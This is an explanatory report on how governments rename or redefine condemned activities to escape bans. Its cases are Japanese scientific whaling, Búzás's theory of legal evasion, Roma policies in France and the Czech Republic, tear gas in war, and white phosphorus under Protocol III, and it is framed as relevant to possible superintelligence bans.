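# Renaming and redefining to escape a taboo: weapons, torture and superintelligence

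## What is definitional evasion, and why does stigma invite it?

Definitional evasion means continuing a condemned activity while arguing that it falls outside the definition of what people condemn. Governments have argued this way about chemical weapons, incendiary weapons and torture. The issue now extends to artificial intelligence because of proposals in 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. If such a ban came, or if building superintelligence became shameful, developers and governments might continue the work under another name. An older dispute about whales shows the pattern most clearly.

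In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, which exempted it from the moratorium, but withdrew its objection in 1986 under pressure from the United States. The following season it started a research programme in the Antarctic, called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Article VIII of the convention lets any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions that government thinks fit. It exempts such killing from the convention's other rules and allows the meat to be sold. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005, with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. In *Opening Statement Of Japans Minoru Morimoto To IWC*, Morimoto told the commission that Japan's research programmes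 were "perfectly legal under Article VIII".

Australia disagreed and sued. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges of the International Court of Justice accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research but declined to define the term. To decide whether Japan was killing the whales *for the purposes of* research, they checked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its own stated aims, and found that they were not. Crews had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. The yearly minke catch had varied between 853 and 103, yet Japan had changed neither its targets nor the aims that supposedly required them. Crews had killed no humpbacks. The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them.

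The Japanese government was disappointed by the judgment but promised to abide by it, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not cover Japan's North Pacific hunt or rule out future whaling within the convention. By November Japan had proposed a new Antarctic research programme. In December 2018 it gave up the argument and announced that it would leave the convention, hunt commercially in its own waters from July 2019, and stop taking whales in the Antarctic (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018). The moratorium is still in force after 40 years. Alberts (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the latest attempt to open a path back to commercial hunting failed in October.

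### Norms, taboos and stigma

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how certain kinds of actors ought to behave, such as that doctors keep their patients' secrets or that states do not seize their neighbours' territory. A *taboo* is a norm against something that people consider unthinkable or shameful, such as eating the dead, and not merely against their interests. *Stigma* is the disgrace that attaches to an activity and to anyone others see engaging in it.

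Whether an activity is stigmatized depends on who is judging it. The Japanese government's 2018 statement describes whaling as a source of food and a support for local communities and their culture, while campaigners elsewhere consider it a disgrace. A new name has to satisfy the people who find the activity shameful, so it is always worth asking who they are.

Superintelligence is hard to make taboo, because a taboo on building it would work only if people could recognise it when somebody built it. The broad definition given above is little help in classifying borderline systems, and people disagree about whether anyone can define superintelligence well enough for a statute.

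### Búzás's theory of evasion

The political scientist Zoltán Búzás gives the most systematic account of how states do this. *Evading international law* (Búzás, 2017) begins by criticising other scholars for mostly sorting conduct into obeying the law and breaking it. Búzás separates the letter of a treaty (its operative articles) from its purpose, which drafters often state in the preamble. A state can follow both, or it can break both, as the Soviet Union did when it hunted whales with little regard for quotas or protected species. A government whose ship loses radio contact in a storm, and so keeps hunting after the season closes, breaks the letter while trying to honour the purpose. A state evades the law when it deliberately keeps to the letter but defeats the purpose, in order to shrink an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. Búzás calls the result a "false positive", because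 an observer who checks the conduct against the text will record compliance, though the harm may be much the same as if the state had broken the rule.

Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, traces the opening for evasion to the moment when governments turn a norm into law. The drafters carry the norm over imperfectly, leaving a *norm-law gap* between what the legal text forbids and what the norm behind it condemns. The main example is racial equality. Helfer (2022), in a review titled *Evading International Norms*, explains that Búzás takes this norm to include equal treatment, equal opportunity and equal outcomes, which is more than the treaties require. The width of a gap depends partly on drafting and partly on who interprets the text. It is narrower when judges read an article in light of the treaty's purpose than when they keep to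 the bare wording. Japan had years of leeway under Article VIII because no court was in a position to interpret the article for it.

A gap leads to evasion only when the actor also faces pressure both from groups that want the norm violated and from groups that want it upheld. Full compliance angers the first group, while open violation brings lawsuits and condemnation from the second. A treaty's official exceptions, if it has any, may be too narrow. When each of these options is too damaging, unavailable or inadequate, a state with good lawyers will turn to the gap. Búzás's cases suggest that evaders tend to be democracies with some respect for the rule of law, since a government that didn't care about legality wouldn't need the gap.

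France's treatment of Roma shows the whole sequence. European Union law gives EU citizens the right to move to other member states and, under certain conditions, to live there. Around 2010, about 15,000 to 20,000 Roma from Romania and Bulgaria were living in France, and much of the French public wanted them gone. In August 2010 a secret interior ministry memo told prefects to carry out at least one eviction or expulsion operation a week, with priority to Roma. The memo was plainly discriminatory, and when it leaked, the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France dropped every reference to Roma, and the Commission suspended its action. Officials relied on other means, including "humanitarian aid for return", which paid 300 euros per adult and 100 per child to people who left voluntarily. In 2011 France repatriated 10,600 immigrants, of whom 8,692 were Romanian or Bulgarian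 citizens. Búzás doubts how voluntary such departures were, given the families' poverty, police intimidation and the threat of expulsion behind the offer. A senior official told him that the method was to obey European law strictly but "use all the margins that were available".

The other long case in Búzás's *Evading International Norms* (2021) is that of Czech schools from 1993 to 2017. By the mid-1980s almost half of Roma children attended "special schools" for children with mental disabilities. A new Schools Act abolished the name in 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Eliminate second-rate education for Roma in the Czech Republic* (2010), the schools became "practical elementary schools" but still taught a limited curriculum to children the authorities selected in essentially the same way. In some places more than 80 per cent of the pupils were Roma. The European Court of Human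 Rights ruled in 2007 that placing Roma children in special schools had been discriminatory, but by then no school had that name. The authorities later introduced a track with "adjusted outcomes" for pupils with diagnosed disabilities. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Persistence of Segregation of Roma Students in the Czech Republic* found that this track replicated the special school model.

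The Czech case fits the theory less well than the French one. Búzás describes both as technically legal violations of a norm, or "awful but lawful", but in the Czech case a court found a breach of the law. The conduct was lawful only between the adoption of each new name and the judgment or complaint that followed.

### Four ways to do it

Búzás is more interested in the gap between text and norm than in how people use words to exploit it. These tactics come in at least four kinds. The division is this report's own, and actual cases often mix the kinds.

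*Relabelling* gives an activity a milder name without changing it. For example, a restaurant that has promised not to raise its prices might add a "kitchen appreciation fee" to every bill. The Czech practical schools are another example.

*Narrowing* keeps the stigmatized term but defines it so strictly that it no longer covers one's own conduct. For example, a man who has told his family that he gave up smoking might count only the cigarettes he buys himself. He may then smoke half a packet of his friends' cigarettes at a party and feel that he has kept his word.

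*Splitting* divides a forbidden project into parts, none of which meets the definition alone. An office manager who needs approval for any purchase over 5,000 dollars might place two orders of 3,000 dollars on consecutive days. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, an international standard for the capital that banks must hold against losses, a credit guarantee of more than a year required a bank to hold capital against it. Banks therefore split longer guarantees into 364-day ones, renewing each just before it expired.

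*Dilution*, the opposite of narrowing, stretches the stigmatised word over so many ordinary things that it no longer distinguishes any of them. A cashier caught with money from the till replies that everyone in the building is a thief, since everyone has taken a pen home. The cashier doesn't deny the charge but makes it mean much less. Dilution has no real counterpart in Búzás's cases, because it needs no legal text and no gap. It works directly on the audience, and people can dilute a word without intending to protect any particular conduct.

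### Why stigma in particular

People try to manipulate definitions wherever a penalty depends on a category, even without stigma. The Basel rules carried no taboo, yet banks shifted more than 200 billion dollars around them, by Federal Reserve estimates that Búzás cites. But stigma depends on categories more completely than most penalties do. A tax on each tonne of coal burned stays the same whatever the owner calls the furnace. An act brings disgrace only when onlookers classify it as the shameful thing, so the natural way to escape disgrace is to change the classification, and changing a name is usually much easier than changing what one does.

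A toy calculation makes the dependence clearer. Suppose that giving up the activity would cost an actor *c*, and that carrying on openly would bring disgrace worth *S*. Carrying on under a new name costs a small amount *r* for the lawyers and the publicity, and the audience accepts the new name with probability *p*. If the audience rejects it, the full disgrace follows. The expected cost of renaming is then

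*r* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

Renaming beats carrying on openly whenever *r* is less than *pS*, which is nearly always true when the disgrace is large and renaming is easy. It beats giving up whenever *r* + (1 − *p*)*S* is less than *c*. For example, if *c* is 10, *S* is 50 and *r* is 1, renaming has an expected loss of 6 when the audience accepts the new name nine times in ten, so the activity continues. If the audience accepts it half the time, the expected loss is 26 and the actor does better to stop.

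A stronger stigma always makes renaming more attractive than defiance, so evasion should become more common as a taboo hardens. Scholars of norms dispute whether this shows that the taboo is weak or strong. Whether a stronger stigma also makes people stop depends on *p*, how readily the audience accepts the new word. The calculation leaves out at least the risk that an actor whose euphemism fails will look dishonest as well as guilty and end up worse off than if it had been frank.

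Búzás's evidence bears on *p*. He expects evasion to protect states better against courts than against public shaming, because critics can keep appealing to the norm after the legal argument has failed. Critics did so in France, where Viviane Reding, a vice-president of the Commission, called the treatment of the Roma a "disgrace", but the removals continued. He thinks public pressure probably reduced Japan's whale catch without ending it. He also says evasion would protect states against both courts and shaming if the public judged decency by legality.

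### Telling evasion from honest disagreement

Most words have vague edges, and people can disagree about them without any wish to cheat, as the judges in the whaling case did. Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, held that a court must presume a state's good faith, and that only "hard conclusive evidence" could prove otherwise. He saw nothing wrong with Japan collecting data, because the moratorium was supposed to be open to review and a review needs data. The majority avoided the issue of officials' motives by asking whether the programme made sense as research.

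An outsider who does want to judge an actor's good faith can check three things. The first is whether the actor adopted its definition only after it had planned the conduct. The second is whether it applies the definition to its rivals. An actor that calls the same act "research" at home and "poaching" abroad doesn't really have a definition. The third is whether it states its definition in public, where others can attack it, or keeps the version it uses in a memo. France fails badly on the third, since the ministry's priority to Roma was secret and disappeared from the instructions once newspapers had it.

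Japan's record is mixed. The timing looks bad, because Japan started a very large research programme the season after it gave up its objection to the moratorium, and Búzás quotes an official who said the aim was to ensure that whaling could "continue in some form or another". But the research exemption was decades older than the moratorium and open to every member, so Japan claimed no privilege that it denied to others. It also defended its reading openly to its critics, year after year. Someone who judged Japan only by its treatment of rivals and its openness might well side with Owada.

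So the test can provide evidence of evasion but can't settle the question, and timing is its weakest part when the technology is new. If a company first has to define superintelligence because a ban is under discussion, its definition will come late whether or not the company is honest. In such cases it also helps to use the Court's method, which was to take the stated purpose at face value and check whether the scale and design of the activity fit it. That method requires records. The judges could compare the 850 whales Japan planned to kill with the 103 it did kill because Japan had submitted its research plan to the commission's scientists and the catch figures were available.

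## How did tear gas and white phosphorus stay outside weapons bans?

Tear gas and white phosphorus can both drive soldiers out of trenches and cellars into the open, where they are easier to shoot. Governments have argued that each falls outside the bans that seem to cover it: tear gas because police use it on rioters, and white phosphorus because it makes smoke. These arguments rely on the wording of different treaties, and the one about smoke has held up much better.

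### Tear gas in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war. Governments soon disagreed about whether "other gases" included tear gas. Britain said in 1930 that it did. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and its view mattered little until March 1965, when reporters revealed that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas in Vietnam. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that police forces around the world used the same gases on rioters.

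CS, a powder that burns the eyes, nose and throat, became the main gas used in Vietnam. American officials called it a *riot control agent*, but troops used it in combat, blowing it into tunnels and bunkers. By 1966 helicopter crews were also dropping it on suspected enemy positions before bombing raids, so that people who fled the gas would be above ground when the bombs fell.

Inside the US government, officials treated tear gas separately from lethal chemical weapons. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), since declassified, lists the armies that had used lethal chemicals: both sides in the First World War, Italy in Abyssinia, Japan in China, and the United Arab Republic in Yemen. It lists American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam separately and notes that the other side had also used small quantities of tear gas. Smoke, flame and incendiary agents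 did not count as chemical weapons, which later mattered for white phosphorus.

In December 1969, the UN General Assembly declared in Resolution 2603 A that international law prohibited using any chemical agent in international armed conflict for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. That wording covered both tear gas and the herbicides that American aircraft were spraying on forests and crops. Eighty states voted for the resolution, 36 abstained, and only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. The resolution was not binding, and the many abstentions make it weak evidence that states agreed on the law, but the vote showed that very few states openly supported the United States.

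Britain then narrowed its interpretation of the Protocol. In February 1970 Foreign Secretary Michael Stewart told Parliament that the 1930 view still held for the tear gases of that time, but that CS was less harmful and so lay outside the Protocol. The timing looks suspicious, because police in Northern Ireland had started using CS the previous August. But Britain had less need of the argument than the timing suggests, since the Protocol covers only war and had never stopped police from using gas at home.

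### The order of 1975

President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons in November 1969. The pledge did not cover riot control agents or herbicides, according to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 on that understanding, and the Foreign Relations Committee declined to advance it. The deadlock ended only when President Ford's administration agreed to give up most battlefield uses of riot control agents and herbicides.

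Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, promised that American forces would not be the first to use tear gas in a war, "except in defensive military modes to save lives". The order gives four examples of such exceptions: controlling rioting prisoners of war, dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen, rescuing downed aircrews in remote areas, and protecting convoys behind the lines. The words "such as" leave the list open, but troops need the President's approval in advance for any of these uses.

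Ford gave up these uses "as a matter of national policy". The United States therefore conceded nothing about the meaning of the Protocol, and a later president could change the policy without breaking a treaty. Officials also kept the old classification. A later US Department of Defense directive on chemical warfare planning excluded riot control agents, herbicides, smoke and incendiaries, and referred readers to Ford's order for the rules on tear gas.

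### How the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with tear gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its drafters wanted to ban making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. That was difficult because factories, farms and hospitals need many of the same substances. A list of forbidden chemicals also would not have covered any invented later.

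Their answer was the *general purpose criterion* in Article II(1). As published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty from The Hague, the text counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. Article II(9) gives the permitted purposes:

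- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes, provided that nobody uses a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including the control of riots at home

The Convention lists only the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals, so anyone holding one needs a permitted reason. It does not define a chemical-weapons purpose, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out. Renaming a chemical doesn't exempt it, because the rule doesn't depend on names. For example, a waterworks may store chlorine to disinfect water, but the same chlorine in mortar bombs is a weapon.

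States could evade a rule about purposes by lying about them, and the phrase about types and quantities guards against this. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes the phrase as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. It helps because inspectors can count shells even though they can't observe a government's intent. The International Court of Justice later tested Japan's whaling in much the same way.

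CS is a toxic chemical under the treaty because it causes temporary incapacitation. It is also a riot control agent, which Article II(7) defines as any chemical not listed in the treaty's Schedules that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects "which disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. If a police force holds CS hand grenades for use against riots, Article II(9)(d) permits that purpose and the grenades are suited to it, so they are not chemical weapons. If a soldier throws one of those grenades into an enemy trench, he is using its toxic effect to win a fight, which no permitted purpose covers. Article I(5) separately forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

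The separate ban in Article I(5) raised doubt about whether the general purpose criterion already covered tear gas, because the ban would seem redundant if it did. Stephen Ledogar, who had represented the United States in the negotiations, told the Senate in April 1994 that the Convention prohibited riot control agents as a method of warfare but did not consider them chemical weapons. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied in June, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, that this was wrong. They argued that the drafters almost certainly added Article I(5) to avoid repeating a dispute over the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had claimed for years did not cover tear gas.

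On Ledogar's reading, a state could make and store any quantity of tear gas in any form so long as it never fired it in war. Chayes and his co-authors tested this reading with the example of a stockpile of howitzer shells full of CS. The shells have no use in farming, industry or policing, and training troops in protective gear might take a few but not a stockpile. The only purpose left is war, so on their reading the shells are chemical weapons and the owner must declare and destroy them. I think the treaty's text favours their reading, since its definition of a toxic chemical expressly includes anything that temporarily incapacitates. Congress nevertheless sided with Ledogar in a defence act of January 2006, declaring it American policy that riot control agents are not chemical weapons.

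### What "method of warfare" leaves open

The Convention does not define "method of warfare". Chayes and colleagues proposed that it should cover any use of a toxic chemical, for its toxic effect, against enemy combatants, whatever the motive. It should cover use against civilians and other noncombatants only if that use advances a specific military objective. They made the rule stricter for combatants because gas used on an enemy nearly always serves a military aim, and if states could plead humane intentions, they would do so constantly.

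They then applied this rule to the four uses in Ford's order.

| Use in the 1975 order | Lawful under the Convention? | Reason given by Chayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling rioting prisoners of war | Yes | Prisoners are noncombatants, and the military aim is remote |
| Attackers screened by civilians | No | The gas reaches enemy combatants, and stripping away their cover is a military aim |
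| Rescuing aircrews in remote areas | Sometimes | Troops may use it on noncombatants but not on enemy combatants |
| Protecting convoys behind the lines | Sometimes | It depends on whether the attackers belong to an organised force fighting a war |

Later that month President Clinton similarly told the Senate that the Convention ruled out tear gas where combatants and civilians were mixed together, even for humane reasons. The Senate was unhappy with this, and when it approved the treaty in 1997, it made its consent conditional on the President leaving Ford's order unaltered. It also listed operations in which American forces could use tear gas even against combatants, including certain peacekeeping missions. Most readers of the treaty think it forbids some of the uses that Ford's order allows.

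Civil wars are a harder problem because a government fighting rebels on its own soil can say that it is enforcing the criminal law, and law enforcement is a permitted purpose. To prevent this, Chayes and his co-authors proposed that no act should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. They also proposed limiting law enforcement to places where a state has legal authority to enforce its laws, so that an army could not gas people abroad and call it policing. These are sensible readings, but three scholars proposed them and they are not part of the treaty.

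Some soldiers and politicians think the distinction is perverse. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, that American troops could often shoot a person dead but not use a non-lethal gas on him. His case would be strong if troops used tear gas only in place of bullets, but in Vietnam commanders also used it to make bullets and bombs more effective. Chayes and colleagues also worried that including tear gas in training and doctrine would accustom armies to using chemicals and lead them back to worse ones.

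### Schelling's case for "no gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a complete ban might last when a partial one would not. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces the main passages. Schelling began by noting that the armies of the Second World War had not used gas on each other in Europe. He thought the Geneva Protocol helped by offering a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, and that each kept it because the other could retaliate.

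Enemies at war can't negotiate the details of such a rule, so each has to guess which limit the other will observe. They might use gas only on soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might be fairer than a total ban. But if the two sides guess differently, each will think the other has cheated, and the restraint may collapse. "No gas" is the one rule both can guess. Schelling thought the same of nuclear weapons, and added that an exception for one special target makes it easier to find a second and a third.

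Vietnam fits the argument fairly well. The United States defended tear gas as a humane tool for awkward situations, and within about a year was using it to help bombers kill people. The longer record supports the argument less well. Italy, Japan and the United Arab Republic broke a clear rule against lethal gas, each against an opponent with little or no gas to retaliate with. Schelling's line needs both simplicity and a threat of retaliation to hold.

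The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines the two rules in a way Schelling did not consider, with "no gas" for war and "some gas" for police. This division is clearer than a rule allowing gas on some battlefields and not others, and the treaty puts in writing the details that enemies could not work out by guessing. If Schelling was right, trouble should come through the police exemption. Two cases test this. In one, a government used a stronger chemical in a setting it called law enforcement. In the other, soldiers used the police chemical in war.

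### The Moscow theatre and the decision of 2021

In October 2002 about 40 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic through the building and stormed it. All the attackers died, as did 129 hostages, according to a figure the US State Department later used. The gas killed most of these hostages, many after rescuers laid them on their backs or left them without medical care. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. British government chemists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing or in their urine.

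Russia could call this law enforcement, since the attackers had committed a serious crime in the capital. But the effects of a riot control agent must wear off soon after exposure ends, and those of the drugs did not. The Convention did not explicitly limit police to riot control agents. Chayes and colleagues had predicted this difficulty eight years earlier. They noted that a state must declare the chemicals it keeps for riot control, but not those it says are for other law-enforcement purposes. They proposed that only riot control agents should count as a suitable "type" for law enforcement, apart from chemicals used for court-ordered executions.

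In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia could justify using the gas, given the danger that the attackers would blow up the building. But it found that the authorities had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly. The court ruled under human rights law and did not resolve the chemical weapons question.

On 1 December 2021, the members of the OPCW adopted a proposal led by Australia, Switzerland and the United States on aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, the kind used in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes the decision as forbidding their use in national law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, according to a State Department statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol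 nerve agents*. The decision covers anaesthetics and similar drugs, not the nerve agents mentioned in that headline, such as sarin, which the Convention already bans as weapons. The State Department said that countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement (ANI, 2021).

Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that it contradicted the Convention and failed to name the chemicals it covered. He said about 10,000 such substances exist, with uses that include farming and medicine. But the decision concerns spraying them at people, and chemists could evade a rule that named particular chemicals by slightly changing a molecule. His legal objection is stronger, because the decision is an agreed "understanding" of the treaty and not an amendment. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the ten opponents may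 not feel bound by it.

The police exemption allowed something much more dangerous than tear gas, roughly as one would expect from Schelling's argument. Governments took 19 years to prohibit it, and they did so by writing another complete ban into the exemption.

### CS on the front in Ukraine

Evidence of tear gas in Russia's war on Ukraine built up slowly. On 1 May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The likely motive was to dislodge Ukrainian troops from fortified positions, according to the US statement in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*. Six days later the OPCW still considered both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*.

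In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) announced similar results for grenades from dugouts.

The third case shows most fully how such an inquiry works. On 28 February 2025 Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video signal of a small drone. In the video, one guard recognised the power lines that cross the Dnieper between his post and the nuclear plant on the Russian-held bank. The head of the post fired at the drone from about 30 metres, and it came down and burned. Two gas grenades lay beside it. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), inspectors interviewed six people, checked the photographs' time and place data, and confirmed an unbroken chain of custody for seven samples.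 The laboratories found CS in both grenades and in nearby soil and plants, and very low levels of it in soil 15 metres away and on the drone's frame.

None of these reports named a culprit. Ukraine tried to name one on 17 November 2026, in a report on a grenade dropped into a trench in September 2024. It was the first investigation to link CS to the Russian military, according to the Associated Press account in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), and part of the evidence was a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW had confirmed CS in samples from the scene and considered Ukraine's methods sound, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Fenbert (2026) reported in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* that officials from 34 countries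 and the European Union called on Russia to stop on 25 November. They also asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, which it had not yet done.

The use itself is better established than its scale. Ukraine counts about 14,000 incidents, of which 3,000 left troops needing medical attention. In July 2025, Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW of more than 9,905 cases and 2,591 patients up to June, and said that the overwhelming majority of cases involved munitions of unspecified types. The OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of places, and its published results show CS but not chloropicrin. The public evidence is therefore weaker for the more alarming American charge that chloropicrin was used.

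Russia denies the accusation. Its envoy said that Ukraine's 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, which Ukraine denies. Russia's denials are hard to reconcile with its own television coverage. The UK (2024) told the OPCW that in May 2024 a Russia Today reporter presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainians.

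Russia has not, at least in these exchanges, repeated Rusk's argument that tear gas is just what police use. Article I(5) makes that argument useless when two armies are fighting from trenches. Anyone caught using tear gas there has to dispute the facts, which can be tested against evidence from samples and witnesses. The case supports Schelling in one respect, because police grenades are legal to make and armies can therefore always get them. But Russian troops knew where the line was. Whether their use of tear gas has weakened the wider taboo on chemical weapons is a separate dispute.

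### White phosphorus and Protocol III

White phosphorus is a waxy solid that catches fire in air. It burns at around 800 degrees Celsius and gives off thick white smoke, which hides troops and can interfere with infrared sights. On skin it can burn down to the bone, and fragments left in a wound may reignite when a doctor removes the dressing. An army can use it to make smoke, mark a target, light up the ground or set things on fire, sometimes with the same shell.

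The Chemical Weapons Convention rarely applies to white phosphorus. Heat and smoke are not toxic properties, so an army that uses it only for those effects has a permitted military purpose under Article II(9)(c). Peter Kaiser, a spokesman for the OPCW, said in 2005 that white phosphorus would become a prohibited weapon if soldiers used it for its toxic or caustic effects on people. The more relevant law is Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was agreed in 1980 mainly with napalm in mind.

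Protocol III restricts the use of incendiary weapons but does not ban them outright. It forbids attacking civilians with them, and forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Artillery may fire them at such a target if it is clearly separate from the civilians and the gunners take all feasible precautions. Under Article 1, these rules apply only to munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. The article excludes munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects, such as smoke shells, tracers and flares.

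The exclusion had a reasonable purpose. Tracer bullets and flares also start fires, and few armies would have accepted a treaty that treated them like napalm. But white phosphorus makes smoke by burning, so the burns it causes aren't an accidental side effect. Under the treaty, a shell that scatters more than a hundred burning wedges over a neighbourhood is still a smoke shell if it was designed to make smoke, however gunners use it.

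In 2003 American aircraft dropped Mark 77 firebombs in Iraq. When reporters asked about napalm, the Pentagon denied using it, because the new bombs contained a different fuel mixture. Officials later accepted that the effects were remarkably similar. The relabelling had no legal effect, since Protocol III covers firebombs as weapons primarily designed to burn, whatever their fuel, and the United States was not then a party to it. The relabelling was meant for the public, which knew the word "napalm" from Vietnam.

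### Fallujah, 2004

American forces attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. In December the State Department rejected reports that they had used illegal weapons. It said that troops had used phosphorus shells very sparingly and only for illumination, firing them into the air and not at enemy fighters.

Soldiers who had been there contradicted this a few months later, apparently without meaning to. In *The Fight for Fallujah*, published in the US Army's magazine *Field Artillery* in 2005, Cobb, LaCour and Hight wrote that they had used white phosphorus for smokescreens and against insurgents whom ordinary explosives could not reach in trenches and holes. In what they called "shake and bake" missions, they used phosphorus to drive the men out and high explosive to kill them.

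In November 2005, an Italian television documentary accused the United States of using chemical weapons in Fallujah, and critics then found the article. Within days a Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Barry Venable, told the BBC that troops had used white phosphorus "as an incendiary weapon against enemy combatants". He denied that white phosphorus was illegal or a chemical weapon. The State Department corrected its earlier statement.

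Venable had a decent legal case. The United States had not joined Protocol III, and even countries that have joined may burn enemy soldiers who are not near civilians. Most of Fallujah's civilians had fled, though thousands had not. But the tactic closely resembles one that Ukraine now accuses Russia of using. In both cases, troops use a substance to force men out of a hole so that others can shoot them. Doing this with CS breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, but doing it with white phosphorus, which can cause far worse injuries, may be lawful because heat, smoke and fear drive the men out.

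Critics also found a 1991 American intelligence report that mentioned Iraq possibly using "phosphorous chemical weapons" on Kurds. The report is weak evidence that American officials defined chemical weapons more broadly for rivals than for friends, because it was an unevaluated account of what a source had said.

When the United States joined Protocol III in January 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons on military targets among civilians if it judged that this would do less harm than the alternatives. It had in mind cases such as a store of biological agents, which fire would destroy but explosives would scatter.

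### Gaza and Lebanon

During the Gaza war of December 2008 and January 2009, Israeli military spokesmen similarly denied using white phosphorus at first, then said only that Israel's weapons complied with international law. Photographs meanwhile showed white streamers bursting over the city. On 15 January, shells hit the main UN compound in Gaza City and set fire to warehouses full of food and medicine.

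Human Rights Watch sent researchers to Gaza after the fighting and that March published *Rain of Fire*, which described six attacks that had killed 12 civilians, seven of them children. Most of the shells the researchers found were American-made 155-millimetre rounds. Each releases 116 phosphorus-soaked felt wedges in the air, which can land up to 125 metres from the burst. The researchers questioned the claim that the army wanted only smoke, because crews had fired some shells over areas where no nearby Israeli troops needed a screen, and an Israeli company made smoke shells without phosphorus that would have worked.

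The Israeli government responded in July 2009 with *The Operation in Gaza*. It said that the shells produced smokescreens to protect tank crews from anti-tank missiles and were not designed to burn anything, and it cited the smoke exclusion in Protocol III as confirmation. Israel is not a party to Protocol III and did not strictly need the exclusion, but it cited the text because the definition fit its shells very well.

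Human Rights Watch based its case on the general laws of war rather than Protocol III. Those laws forbid indiscriminate attacks and require an army to take feasible precautions. Holding anyone responsible under them is slower, because an investigator has to show, for each attack, what the commander knew and what else he could have done. Later that year, a UN fact-finding mission led by Richard Goldstone found that the use of white phosphorus in built-up areas had been reckless, but accepted that international law did not ban the substance.

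Criticism still had some effect. In 2013 the Israeli military told the country's High Court that it would stop using white phosphorus in populated areas, except in two situations disclosed only to the judges. The rule is poor on openness, because nobody outside the courtroom can tell whether a given attack breaks it.

The dispute returned after October 2023, when fighting began on the border between Israel and Lebanon. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that it had verified the use of white phosphorus in at least 17 municipalities in southern Lebanon, and that in five of them shells had burst over residential areas. Lebanon's health ministry had counted 173 people injured by exposure. The Israeli military replied that its main smoke shells contained no white phosphorus. It said that it also had some shells that did, that these were lawful, and that it used them for smokescreens and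 not to attack people or start fires. It added that its procedures kept them out of densely populated areas, with certain exceptions.

The army and Human Rights Watch can both be largely right, because the army is describing what the shell is for and Human Rights Watch is describing what it does. Evidence on the shell's design supports the army's account, and doctors' records support Human Rights Watch's. Under Protocol III, only the purpose counts. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for years to replace this design test with one based on effects, and to apply the same rule to artillery as to aircraft. But a test based on effects could also cover flares, tracers and many explosive shells, so states would have to decide how much burning is too much. Members of the parent convention also make decisions by consensus, and a few, including Russia, have blocked even formal discussion of changes.

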